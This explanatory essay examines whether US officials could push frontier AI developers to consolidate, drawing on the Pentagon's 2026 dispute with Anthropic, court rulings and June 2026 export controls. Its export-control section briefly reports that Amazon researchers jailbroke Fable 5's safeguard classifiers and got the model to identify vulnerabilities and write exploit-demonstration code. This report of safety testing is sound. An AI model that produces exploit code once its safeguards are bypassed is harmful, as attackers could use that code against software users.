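# Could governments press frontier AI developers to merge?

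## What it would mean for a government to press AI developers to merge

A frontier AI developer, or lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. As of December 2026, the five leading labs in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta. Since 2024, several writers have predicted that the US government will combine the leading labs into a single national project, modeled on the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. An advisory commission to Congress has recommended a program of that kind.

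The companies might not want to merge, but each depends on government purchases, licenses, permits or property, and a government could try to reserve these for developers that agree to combine. Still, an official who can cancel a lab's contracts or hold up its exports may have no way to get its board to sign a merger agreement. Consolidation here means fewer independent developers, whether two of them merge, one buys another, or several pool their computing power and staff in one project.

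### The five developers

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026. The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion for a company of about 5,300 employees, Cameron (2026) reported in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. Amazon and Google, which rent chips to Anthropic and also sell their own AI models, together own about 28 percent of it, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). The company's filing for the sale shows that its founders control it and that it has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, according to Hoffman, Gold and Goswami's *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*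 (2026).

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still private. It reportedly raised $11 billion in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and plans to list its shares in 2027, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. Its recent revenue, scaled up to a full year, was about $50 billion. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and held interests in it worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*. Pritchard (2026), in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, put the Foundation's stake at 26 percent and Microsoft's at 27 percent, though the share sales of 2026 have probably reduced both.

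The other three are part of larger companies. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet. Meta builds its models in-house. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX absorbed early in 2026, a few months before SpaceX raised $75 billion in a stock market listing. A government that wanted to merge one of these labs with a rival would have to either separate it from its parent or include the whole parent in the merger.

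Very few people would have to agree to a merger. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, Musk controls SpaceX, and Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can together outvote all other shareholders. Officials therefore know whom to approach, but those people can also refuse without much fear of a shareholder revolt.

### Order, condition, broker, allow, block

A government can do five different things about a merger, and writers on AI policy often run them together.

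A government can block a merger, allow one, or broker one. To block a merger in the United States, the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission sues under the Clayton Act of 1914, and a court decides whether the deal would substantially lessen competition. The government can allow a merger by declining to sue or by giving the companies some protection from such suits. It brokered one in March 2008, when the Federal Reserve and the Treasury arranged the sale of the failing investment bank Bear Stearns to JPMorgan Chase over a weekend. The Federal Reserve later lent $29 billion to support the sale.

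A government can also make a merger the condition of something else. In March 2009 the Obama administration, which was keeping the carmaker Chrysler in business with public loans, gave it 30 days to conclude an alliance with Fiat and offered up to $6 billion more if it succeeded. Chrysler had no other lender, so it agreed. This kind of merger leverage is a government's ability to make refusing a merger worse for a company than accepting it. It is the most relevant of the five for AI developers, but the Chrysler case suggests it is hard to get, because the company was weeks from running out of cash and wanted a partner anyway.

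Finally, a government can order a merger outright. The United States has no tradition of doing this to healthy companies.

The developers have asked only for the milder kinds of help. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety among the labs. He was asking the government to broker or allow joint safety work that antitrust law might forbid, and was not proposing a merger.

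### What US law permits

No federal statute gives the president a general power to order two private companies to merge. A merger is a contract, and under Delaware law, where many large US companies are incorporated, each company's board has to approve the agreement and the shareholders then normally vote on it. Officials can press directors and shareholders to approve a merger but cannot approve it for them.

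The statute writers on AI mention most is the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Title I allows the president to make companies accept government orders and fill them before others, and to allocate materials, services and facilities. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests in a footnote that the executive could use these powers to compel developers to take defense contracts, and could effectively ban large training runs outside a government project by controlling the supply of computing power.

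No court has ruled on that reading. If it held up, the result would be consolidation without a merger, because the rival companies would keep their own boards, shares and staff but have nothing to train models on.

Seizing the companies is harder, because of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April of that year, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to head off a strike. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found no authority for the seizure in either. Congress had considered and rejected a seizure power when it wrote the labor law of 1947. In a separate opinion that later courts have relied on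 more than Black's, Justice Robert Jackson argued that presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will.

In 1952 the DPA contained a power to requisition property. Truman's lawyers thought its procedures were too slow for the emergency, so the administration did not use it. Congress let the power lapse the following year.

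The limits that *Youngstown* places on a president who acts alone do not apply in the same way to Congress. President Woodrow Wilson took over the railroads in December 1917 under a 1916 statute, and the government ran competing lines as a single system until 1920. In 1973 Congress passed a law that folded Penn Central and several other bankrupt northeastern railroads into one new company, Conrail. So the government has used statutes to force private companies to combine, in wartime and after the companies had failed.

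It also costs money, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. At their latest valuations, Anthropic and OpenAI are together worth $2.75 trillion, more than a third of annual federal spending.

### Where the idea comes from

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did most to popularize the idea of merging the labs. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the United States would have some form of government project by 2027 or 2028 and that the leading labs would "(“voluntarily”) merge". He compared this to the labs' 2023 safety commitments to the White House, which were voluntary in roughly the same sense.

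Aschenbrenner expected a joint venture of cloud companies, labs and government rather than literal nationalization. It might be arranged through defense contracts, so that the labs would have roughly the same relationship with the Pentagon as Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and allies would join through something like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner presented this as a forecast more than a recommendation. He wrote at length about why the government would want the labs together, but almost nothing about what would happen if one of them refused.

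The opposing forecast, also from 2024, is soft nationalization, in which the state gains control of private AI companies through contracts, rules and threats, without a change of ownership. Its proponents judged that government consolidation of the labs was unlikely on legal, political and practical grounds. Unlike nuclear physics in 1942, frontier AI already had more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of people working on it. The biggest labs were also too entangled with their parent companies to separate cleanly. Officials had many less drastic tools, including resident inspectors, board seats, licenses for large training runs and control over chips, which together would probably give them what they needed, leaving total nationalization as a last resort.

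Events so far fit this second forecast better. The five developers are still separate companies, and when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the DPA in February 2026, it wanted different terms of service, not a merger. But Aschenbrenner's forecast has not failed, because the period it covers has only just begun.

The most detailed picture of forced consolidation comes from a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), published by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. In August 2027 of the scenario, the White House draws up a contingency plan to use the Defense Production Act to take trailing companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain, the imaginary leading lab. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent.

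The plan takes effect in only one of AI 2027's two endings, the one in which OpenBrain slows down. The rival chief executives first agree to support a form of soft nationalization in return for concessions, including a place in the project. The president then uses the DPA, not a general emergency power, to shut down the AGI projects (those aimed at human-level AI) of the five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Even in this fictional scenario, the president uses the law to complete a deal that the companies have already accepted.

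The writers say that this ending is not a recommendation. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the same group proposed nearly the reverse in July 2026, when it called for delaying superintelligence until 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries.

### Why a government might want one project, and why not

Computing power is the most measurable reason. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates how large a training run a national project could complete by the end of 2027. The estimate is based on the Apollo program, which at its peak took about 0.8 percent of US output, or $244 billion a year today. Three years of spending at that rate, with a fifth set aside for costs other than hardware and with chips improving by 30 percent a year, would buy as much computing power as about $780 billion at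 2025 chip prices. At 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar, running for 100 days at 40 percent utilization, and with a doubling for lower-precision arithmetic, the hardware could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. A separate estimate from Nvidia's sales came to 3 × 10²⁹. Berg and Ho chose 2 × 10²⁹, about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

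Most of that comes from money, which AI developers no longer need a government to provide. Anthropic's $417 billion in future leases and the more than $665 billion in chip and data center commitments that OpenAI was reported to have in July 2026 are spread over several years, but they are already on the scale of the Apollo program.

A state could add computing power to the largest AI project by pooling chips. Berg and Ho estimated that putting the country's AI chips under one organization would multiply that project's computing power by four to five, even with no extra spending. Since the computing power behind the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year, the gain equals roughly one year of growth. They warned that test runs take time however many chips there are, and that a war over Taiwan, one of the likelier triggers for such a project, would also cut off the chip supply.

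A year's gain might matter a great deal to a government that thinks it is in a race with China, but the gain would happen only once.

Aschenbrenner's main reason was security, since he doubted that any private company could keep its models from a determined foreign intelligence service. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, also treats security as one of the main difficulties of a national project. Having fewer competitors might improve safety too. A lab that slows down to test a worrying model loses ground to the others, whereas a merged lab could use some of its lead to be more careful.

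Each of these advantages has a drawback. A single project would give attackers a single target, and its site would be too large to hide. Berg and Ho put the power demand of their training run at 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. A single project would also make only one set of technical bets, while a bad bet among several labs would sink only one of them. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the engineer who writes as jhallard recalled from working at a frontier lab that much of a model's success depends on luck and on judgment that nobody has written down. The same essay describes a scenario in which the government escalates the Pentagon's real dispute with Anthropic. Senior researchers leave, investors lower the company's valuation, and the state ends up controlling a lab that has fallen behind. This thought experiment probably understates how many staff would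 stay for a project they thought mattered, but it describes a risk that the pooled-chip arithmetic leaves out.

Merging the American labs would still leave the foreign ones. In *AI 2027*, the consolidation frightens the Chinese government enough that it considers war. Whoever ran the single project would also hold unusual power at home, and in the scenario some of its leaders start to daydream about using it.

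### Four questions to ask of any lever

Whether a developer's reliance on something gives a government leverage to press for a merger depends on how much the developer needs it, whether it can get it elsewhere, whether the law lets the government attach a condition to it, and whether pressure would push the developer toward a merger or away from one.

Suppose a lab called Halden trains its models in a data center on land leased from a federal agency. The lease expires in a year, and an official tells Halden that it can expect a renewal if it pools its chips with a rival.

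Halden badly needs the site, which holds 60 percent of its chips. But a private landowner in the next state can offer land and power within 20 months, so refusing would leave an eight-month gap in Halden's largest training runs, which would hurt the company but come nowhere near ruining it. The leasing statute lets the agency set terms on rent and environmental damage but doesn't cover who owns the tenant, so Halden would have a good case in court, although the lease might end before the case does. The pressure has also alarmed Halden's investors, who want it to sell itself to a cloud company that owns its own land. If it does, the country will have one fewer independent developer, and the official still won't have the pooled project.

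## Defense contracts: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act to make it accept a contract term. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon shut it out of military work. The dispute is the fullest example so far of what a US government customer can do to a frontier lab that turns it down, although nobody in the government asked Anthropic to merge. Two federal courts have ruled on the dispute, with opposite results.

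### The 2025 agreements

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI). Each allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $200 million but didn't require it to spend anything. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years.

At that point Anthropic was further along in classified work than its rivals. Defense and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and from March 2025 they had a dedicated version called Claude Gov, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company also had a Top Secret facility clearance, received after 18 months of vetting.

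Anthropic's terms of use for the military had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a human decision. These limits were only contractual. Once a Claude model was running on military systems, Anthropic could not read the prompts, change the model or switch it off.

In the fall of 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do with data on Americans. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

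On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put the "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. Every developer with Pentagon work now faced the same demand, and xAI accepted it.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had many other vendors. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier found to endanger national security, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

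The two threats were hard to reconcile. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out in the California case that using the Act would have meant Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation meant the company endangered it.

### What a priority order can demand

Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, the government can put its own orders first by giving a contract a priority rating. The Act protects the supplier from lawsuits by customers whose orders are delayed as a result. Willfully refusing a rated order is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison or a $10,000 fine. The Pentagon rates roughly 300,000 orders a year, mostly for ordinary things like engine parts, and most suppliers hardly notice.

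A rated order for Claude on Anthropic's existing terms would probably have been lawful. It would have required Anthropic to serve the military first if it ran short of computing power. But Hegseth wanted Claude on terms that Anthropic had refused.

The Commerce Department's regulations under the Act allow a supplier to reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet its regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have relied on both grounds, since the two prohibitions had been in its military terms from the beginning and a model retrained to do things Claude refuses to do would be a new product. The government could have answered that Claude Gov was the same software with or without the prohibitions. It could also have argued that "terms of sale" means things like price and payment, because otherwise any supplier could escape a priority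 order by writing conditions into its standard contract. The government's answer looks stronger on the usage terms than on retraining, since dropping a prohibition takes no engineering.

Model weights, the numbers that training produces, are a harder case. Whoever holds them can run the model. The Act's definition of "materials" includes some technical information, so a lawyer could argue that it covers weights. But Anthropic sells the use of its models and keeps ownership of the weights, so an order to hand them over permanently would look much more like the Act's lapsed requisition power.

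No court has decided any of this, because Hegseth never issued the order. Even if he had issued it and won, Anthropic would have remained an independent company with a customer it could not refuse. The Act does let competitors make joint agreements with some protection from antitrust law, but those agreements are voluntary.

### The designations

On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

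Taken literally, that sentence was more dangerous to Anthropic than losing all its government sales, because Anthropic rents its chips from Amazon and Google, which both sell to the military.

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours. It accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" but said its models still would not carry out mass domestic surveillance or direct autonomous weapons. The agreement relied on existing laws and Pentagon policies that restrict both uses, and on OpenAI's control of the cloud service and the safeguards. After criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance a few days later. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater".

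The two companies' positions differed less in practice than the quarrel suggests, but the difference mattered to the Pentagon. Anthropic set its own limits, which would have stayed in place if the law changed, whereas OpenAI's limits depended largely on laws and on policies that the government can change.

On March 3 Hegseth signed formal designations under two different statutes. The government had hardly ever used either one. Lawfare found a single earlier case in public reports, from September 2025. With the two social media posts, that made four separate measures:

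| Measure | What it barred | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive, February 27 | Use of Anthropic's products by any federal agency | Ruled unlawful, August 27 |
| Hegseth's directive, February 27 | Any business with Anthropic by companies that sell to the military | Ruled unlawful, August 27 |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Anthropic's supplying military national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | Ruled unlawful, August 27 |
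| Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Pentagon contracts with Anthropic, and subcontracts that use it for the department's work | Upheld, September 25 |

The designations were much narrower than Hegseth's post. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department's lawyers conceded in court that the § 3252 designation did not stop military contractors from using Claude for their commercial customers or other federal agencies. It did not even stop them from using Claude, under a general license, to write software for a military system. The lawyers said the Pentagon could forbid that, but only under some other authority.

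Some contractors acted before they knew what the measures covered. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about them. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling left contractors more uncertain about what counts as a risk.

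### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Congress requires challenges under § 4713 to go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Its other claims went to Judge Lin in San Francisco.

On March 26 she suspended the measures challenged in her court. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the § 4713 designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the military buys AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. So from April onward contractors could use Claude for other customers but not on Pentagon contracts, MeriTalk reported.

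Lin's final ruling, on August 27, was almost entirely in Anthropic's favor. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that § 3252 did not authorize the designation.

Lin based much of her reasoning on what officials did. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, the department's negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei about the contract that "we are very close here". In April the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model, and White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. Lin could not reconcile these actions with a real fear that Anthropic would sabotage its own product. But she said the department was free to choose any AI vendor.

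The D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into its models had stopped Claude from doing things that government users asked for. The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation, which had left the department unsure whether the model would work when needed.

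On free speech, Katsas concluded from the order of events that Amodei's refusal of a contract term caused the department's action, according to the opinion as excerpted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). He noted that the department had given Anthropic the 2025 agreement even though the company had argued for limits on AI since its founding. The department kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI weapons in January 2026, and acted only after he refused the term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that the statute did not authorize the action. She did not reach the free speech question.

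The disagreement comes partly from the statutes. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, while § 4713 refers to "any person" and adds "otherwise manipulate", wording that is easier to apply to a domestic company with strong views about its product. But the two courts disagreed on free speech after looking at the same events. Katsas's timeline explains well why the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic. It explains less well why the president banned Claude from agencies like the housing finance regulator, or why Hegseth tried to forbid private companies from dealing with Anthropic. Only Lin was reviewing those measures. Michael's memo of March 2 also cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as having raised the risk. The refusal and the publicity probably both played a part.

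Neither ruling is necessarily final. The government was expected to appeal Lin's decision, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Congress may also step in. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that a pending defense bill would prohibit designating a domestic company for declining contract terms.

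The Pentagon had shifted 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by September 10, according to its technology chief (Constantin 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). The department expected to finish by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic might not get that work back even if it wins in every court.

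### How much the contract was worth

The agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or an average of $100 million a year. When Anthropic signed it in July 2025, the company's annualized revenue (its recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $4 billion, so the agreement was worth at most 2.5 percent of revenue. By February 2026, when Hegseth made his threat, annualized revenue had reached $14 billion and the share had fallen to 0.7 percent. In April 2026 the company reported annualized revenue of more than $30 billion, which lowers the share to about 0.3 percent, and its sales have grown since then.

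A company can easily give up 0.3 percent of its revenue. To provide half of Anthropic's revenue at the April rate, the Pentagon would have had to spend $15 billion a year, 150 times the most it could spend under the agreement.

The designation put far more of Anthropic's revenue at risk than losing the contract did. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", mostly through customers who also sell to the government. Even $2 billion would be 20 times the contract's annual value. The Pentagon's leverage over Anthropic therefore came mainly through other companies, and it depended on how broadly the government could write the ban. Lin ruled the broadest version unlawful.

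The remaining § 4713 designation has not deterred investors much. It was still in force when Anthropic listed its shares in November, and the sale raised about 400 times the maximum value of the agreement the company had lost.

### The "Last Supper" of 1993

The Pentagon has pushed an industry to consolidate before, mainly as a customer. Defense procurement spending fell by more than half in the decade after its mid-1980s peak. In 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin invited the heads of the largest contractors to dinner at the Pentagon. His deputy, William Perry, told them there were more companies than the shrinking budget could support and the department would not save the ones that failed. Norman Augustine, who ran the contractor Martin Marietta, later called the dinner the "Last Supper".

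The department then helped to pay for the mergers. From July 1993 it let merging contractors charge part of their restructuring costs, such as closing plants and laying off workers, to existing government contracts, as long as the merger was expected to save the government money. Critics called these payments "payoffs for layoffs". Northrop bought Grumman in 1994, Lockheed and Martin Marietta merged in 1995, and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. But in 1998 the Justice Department sued to stop Lockheed Martin from buying Northrop Grumman, and the companies abandoned the deal.

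In a 2022 report on competition in the defense industry, the Pentagon counted 51 prime contractors in aerospace and defense in the 1990s and five in 2022. The number of tactical missile makers fell from 13 to three. Falling budgets would have forced many of the mergers anyway, but the department clearly sped up the consolidation with the dinner. It did so without choosing the partners or having the legal power to order a merger.

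The pressure to merge worked because the contractors depended on the government. It was the main customer for their fighter jets and missiles, and they needed its permission to sell abroad. It also offered money to companies that combined. Falling sales made a merger an attractive way to survive even without a subsidy.

In 2026 hardly any of these conditions hold. Frontier developers sell mostly to private customers, and their sales are growing very fast. If a Pentagon official told them the department could afford only two of them, the warning would apply to a tiny part of their market. The department has also come to regret the results of the 1990s consolidation, and its 2022 report recommended measures to bring in more suppliers.

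### Could a ban have become a demand to merge?

The September ruling somewhat strengthens the Pentagon's legal position. The majority accepted that a company's refusal to agree to a term about how its model is used could be part of a genuine security risk. But an official who wanted a merger would have to claim that a lab's independence was itself a risk of sabotage or manipulation. Katsas's opinion doesn't go that far, and a court would probably be skeptical.

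Under the majority's reasoning, the problem with Claude was partly who controlled its restrictions, so a new owner who dropped them might solve it. An official could therefore press for a sale less directly, by hinting that the designation would go away afterward without writing that down as a condition. The hint would be hard to challenge in court, but it would give Anthropic little reason to sell, because the military contracts it would get back are worth so little to it.

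Buying from another company was much easier for the Pentagon than pressing for a merger would have been. It had four suppliers under similar agreements, and one of them stepped in on the same day. A merger would have left it with fewer suppliers, and Hegseth's argument to Amodei, that other vendors would accept terms Anthropic would not, depended on there being other vendors.

The ban also made Anthropic a less attractive merger partner. The letter it received on March 4 covered the products of its "subsidiaries and affiliates" as well as its own. OpenAI or Google would have risked its own military business by agreeing to merge with Anthropic that spring.

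## Export controls on models: the June 2026 order against Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, while Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon were still pending, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, unless it first got a license. Anthropic couldn't tell its foreign users from its American ones, so that evening it switched both models off for everyone. The order was the most significant US intervention in an AI company's operations up to then, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The controls lasted 18 days. There is no sign that anyone in the government used them to ask for a merger, but they harmed Anthropic much more than losing its military contract had.

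### The report from Amazon

Anthropic had released the two models on June 9. They share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which it describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, only to a small group of vetted organizations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that, according to a person close to the company who spoke to Reuters, the government had helped test Fable before the release and had approved it.

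Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main shareholders, then found a jailbreak, or a way past the safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the concern on to the White House.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the two sides' conflicting accounts of what happened next. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. Sacks thought the jailbreak could make Fable work as a cyber weapon. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

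Anthropic later tested that claim and found that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. This is fairly good evidence that the reported jailbreak gave an attacker little extra help. A similar trick might still have unlocked something worse, which was presumably what worried officials. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick offered no technical evidence in the order.

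### Eighteen days

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Lutnick required Anthropic to get an individual license before sending either model abroad or releasing it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order did not affect Anthropic's older models.

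Anthropic complied with the order and protested it on the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. It added that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set by statute.

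Anthropic did not sue. Its technical staff met officials almost every day, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the order. On June 26 he partly lifted it, allowing Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 remained offline. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported.

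On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable came back the next day.

### How an is-informed letter works

For most export controls, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a list of the items that need a license and the countries they need one for, and exporters check their products against it. With an is-informed letter, BIS instead privately tells a single company that it now needs a license for a stated item. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public notice or chance to comment.

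BIS had regularly used these letters to stop US companies from sending chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. They often came before a public rule on the same subject, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letter to Anthropic was far broader because it covered every foreign national. BIS could have published a control on all models above some level of capability, but it would have had to choose that level first.

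S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place. He defended this, saying BIS does not need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that it seeks for license applications. Asked about Jassy, he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks.

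Four House members, two from each party, had raised the same issue on June 18 in a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the export control statute requires for emerging technologies. They also asked whether other models, including ones anyone can download, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had tested them all against one standard. Kessler's answer addresses only part of this. Lutnick had relied on both the power to send is-informed letters and a separate power over emerging technologies, and an exemption from review under the first doesn't obviously extend to the second.

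### Deemed exports and Anthropic's own staff

The order applied inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". Under this rule, showing controlled technology to an Indian engineer in California counts as an export to India. The rule covers researchers on work visas but not lawful permanent residents (green card holders).

Such a restriction would affect an AI lab sooner than most exporters, because the leading labs recruit researchers from all over the world. The June 12 letter barred some of Anthropic's employees from a model they had presumably helped to build. Rozenshtein pointed out that these might include people the company needed to fix the flaw that worried officials. He thought a permanent rule of this kind would make it very hard for US labs to hire from abroad.

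On June 26 Lutnick exempted the foreign employees of Anthropic and the approved organizations from the Mythos restriction. The Fable restriction still applied to them until he withdrew the whole order four days later.

The episode was too short to show whether staff would have left. But foreign researchers at a lab under export controls could move to an American rival that had received no letter and be working on a frontier model again within weeks. That would weaken the first lab and strengthen its rival without a merger.

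### Does answering a prompt export anything?

Lutnick's first legal ground was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Commerce had reportedly never used that power. His second was a regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

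That fear had some basis. Mythos 5 could clearly help an intelligence service, and US officials had worried that Anthropic was giving its Mythos models to partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. But the regulation is about particular countries, and it is hard to see how it justifies a ban on Canadians.

The larger problem is that both grounds require something to be exported. When someone in Toronto types a question into Fable, the model runs on Anthropic's servers and sends back text, but its weights stay on those servers. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border as access to a capability, without possession of the technology.

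BIS had long treated this kind of access as outside its rules. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. All three opinions were still on its website when Lutnick sent his letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give Commerce authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought Commerce didn't already have it.

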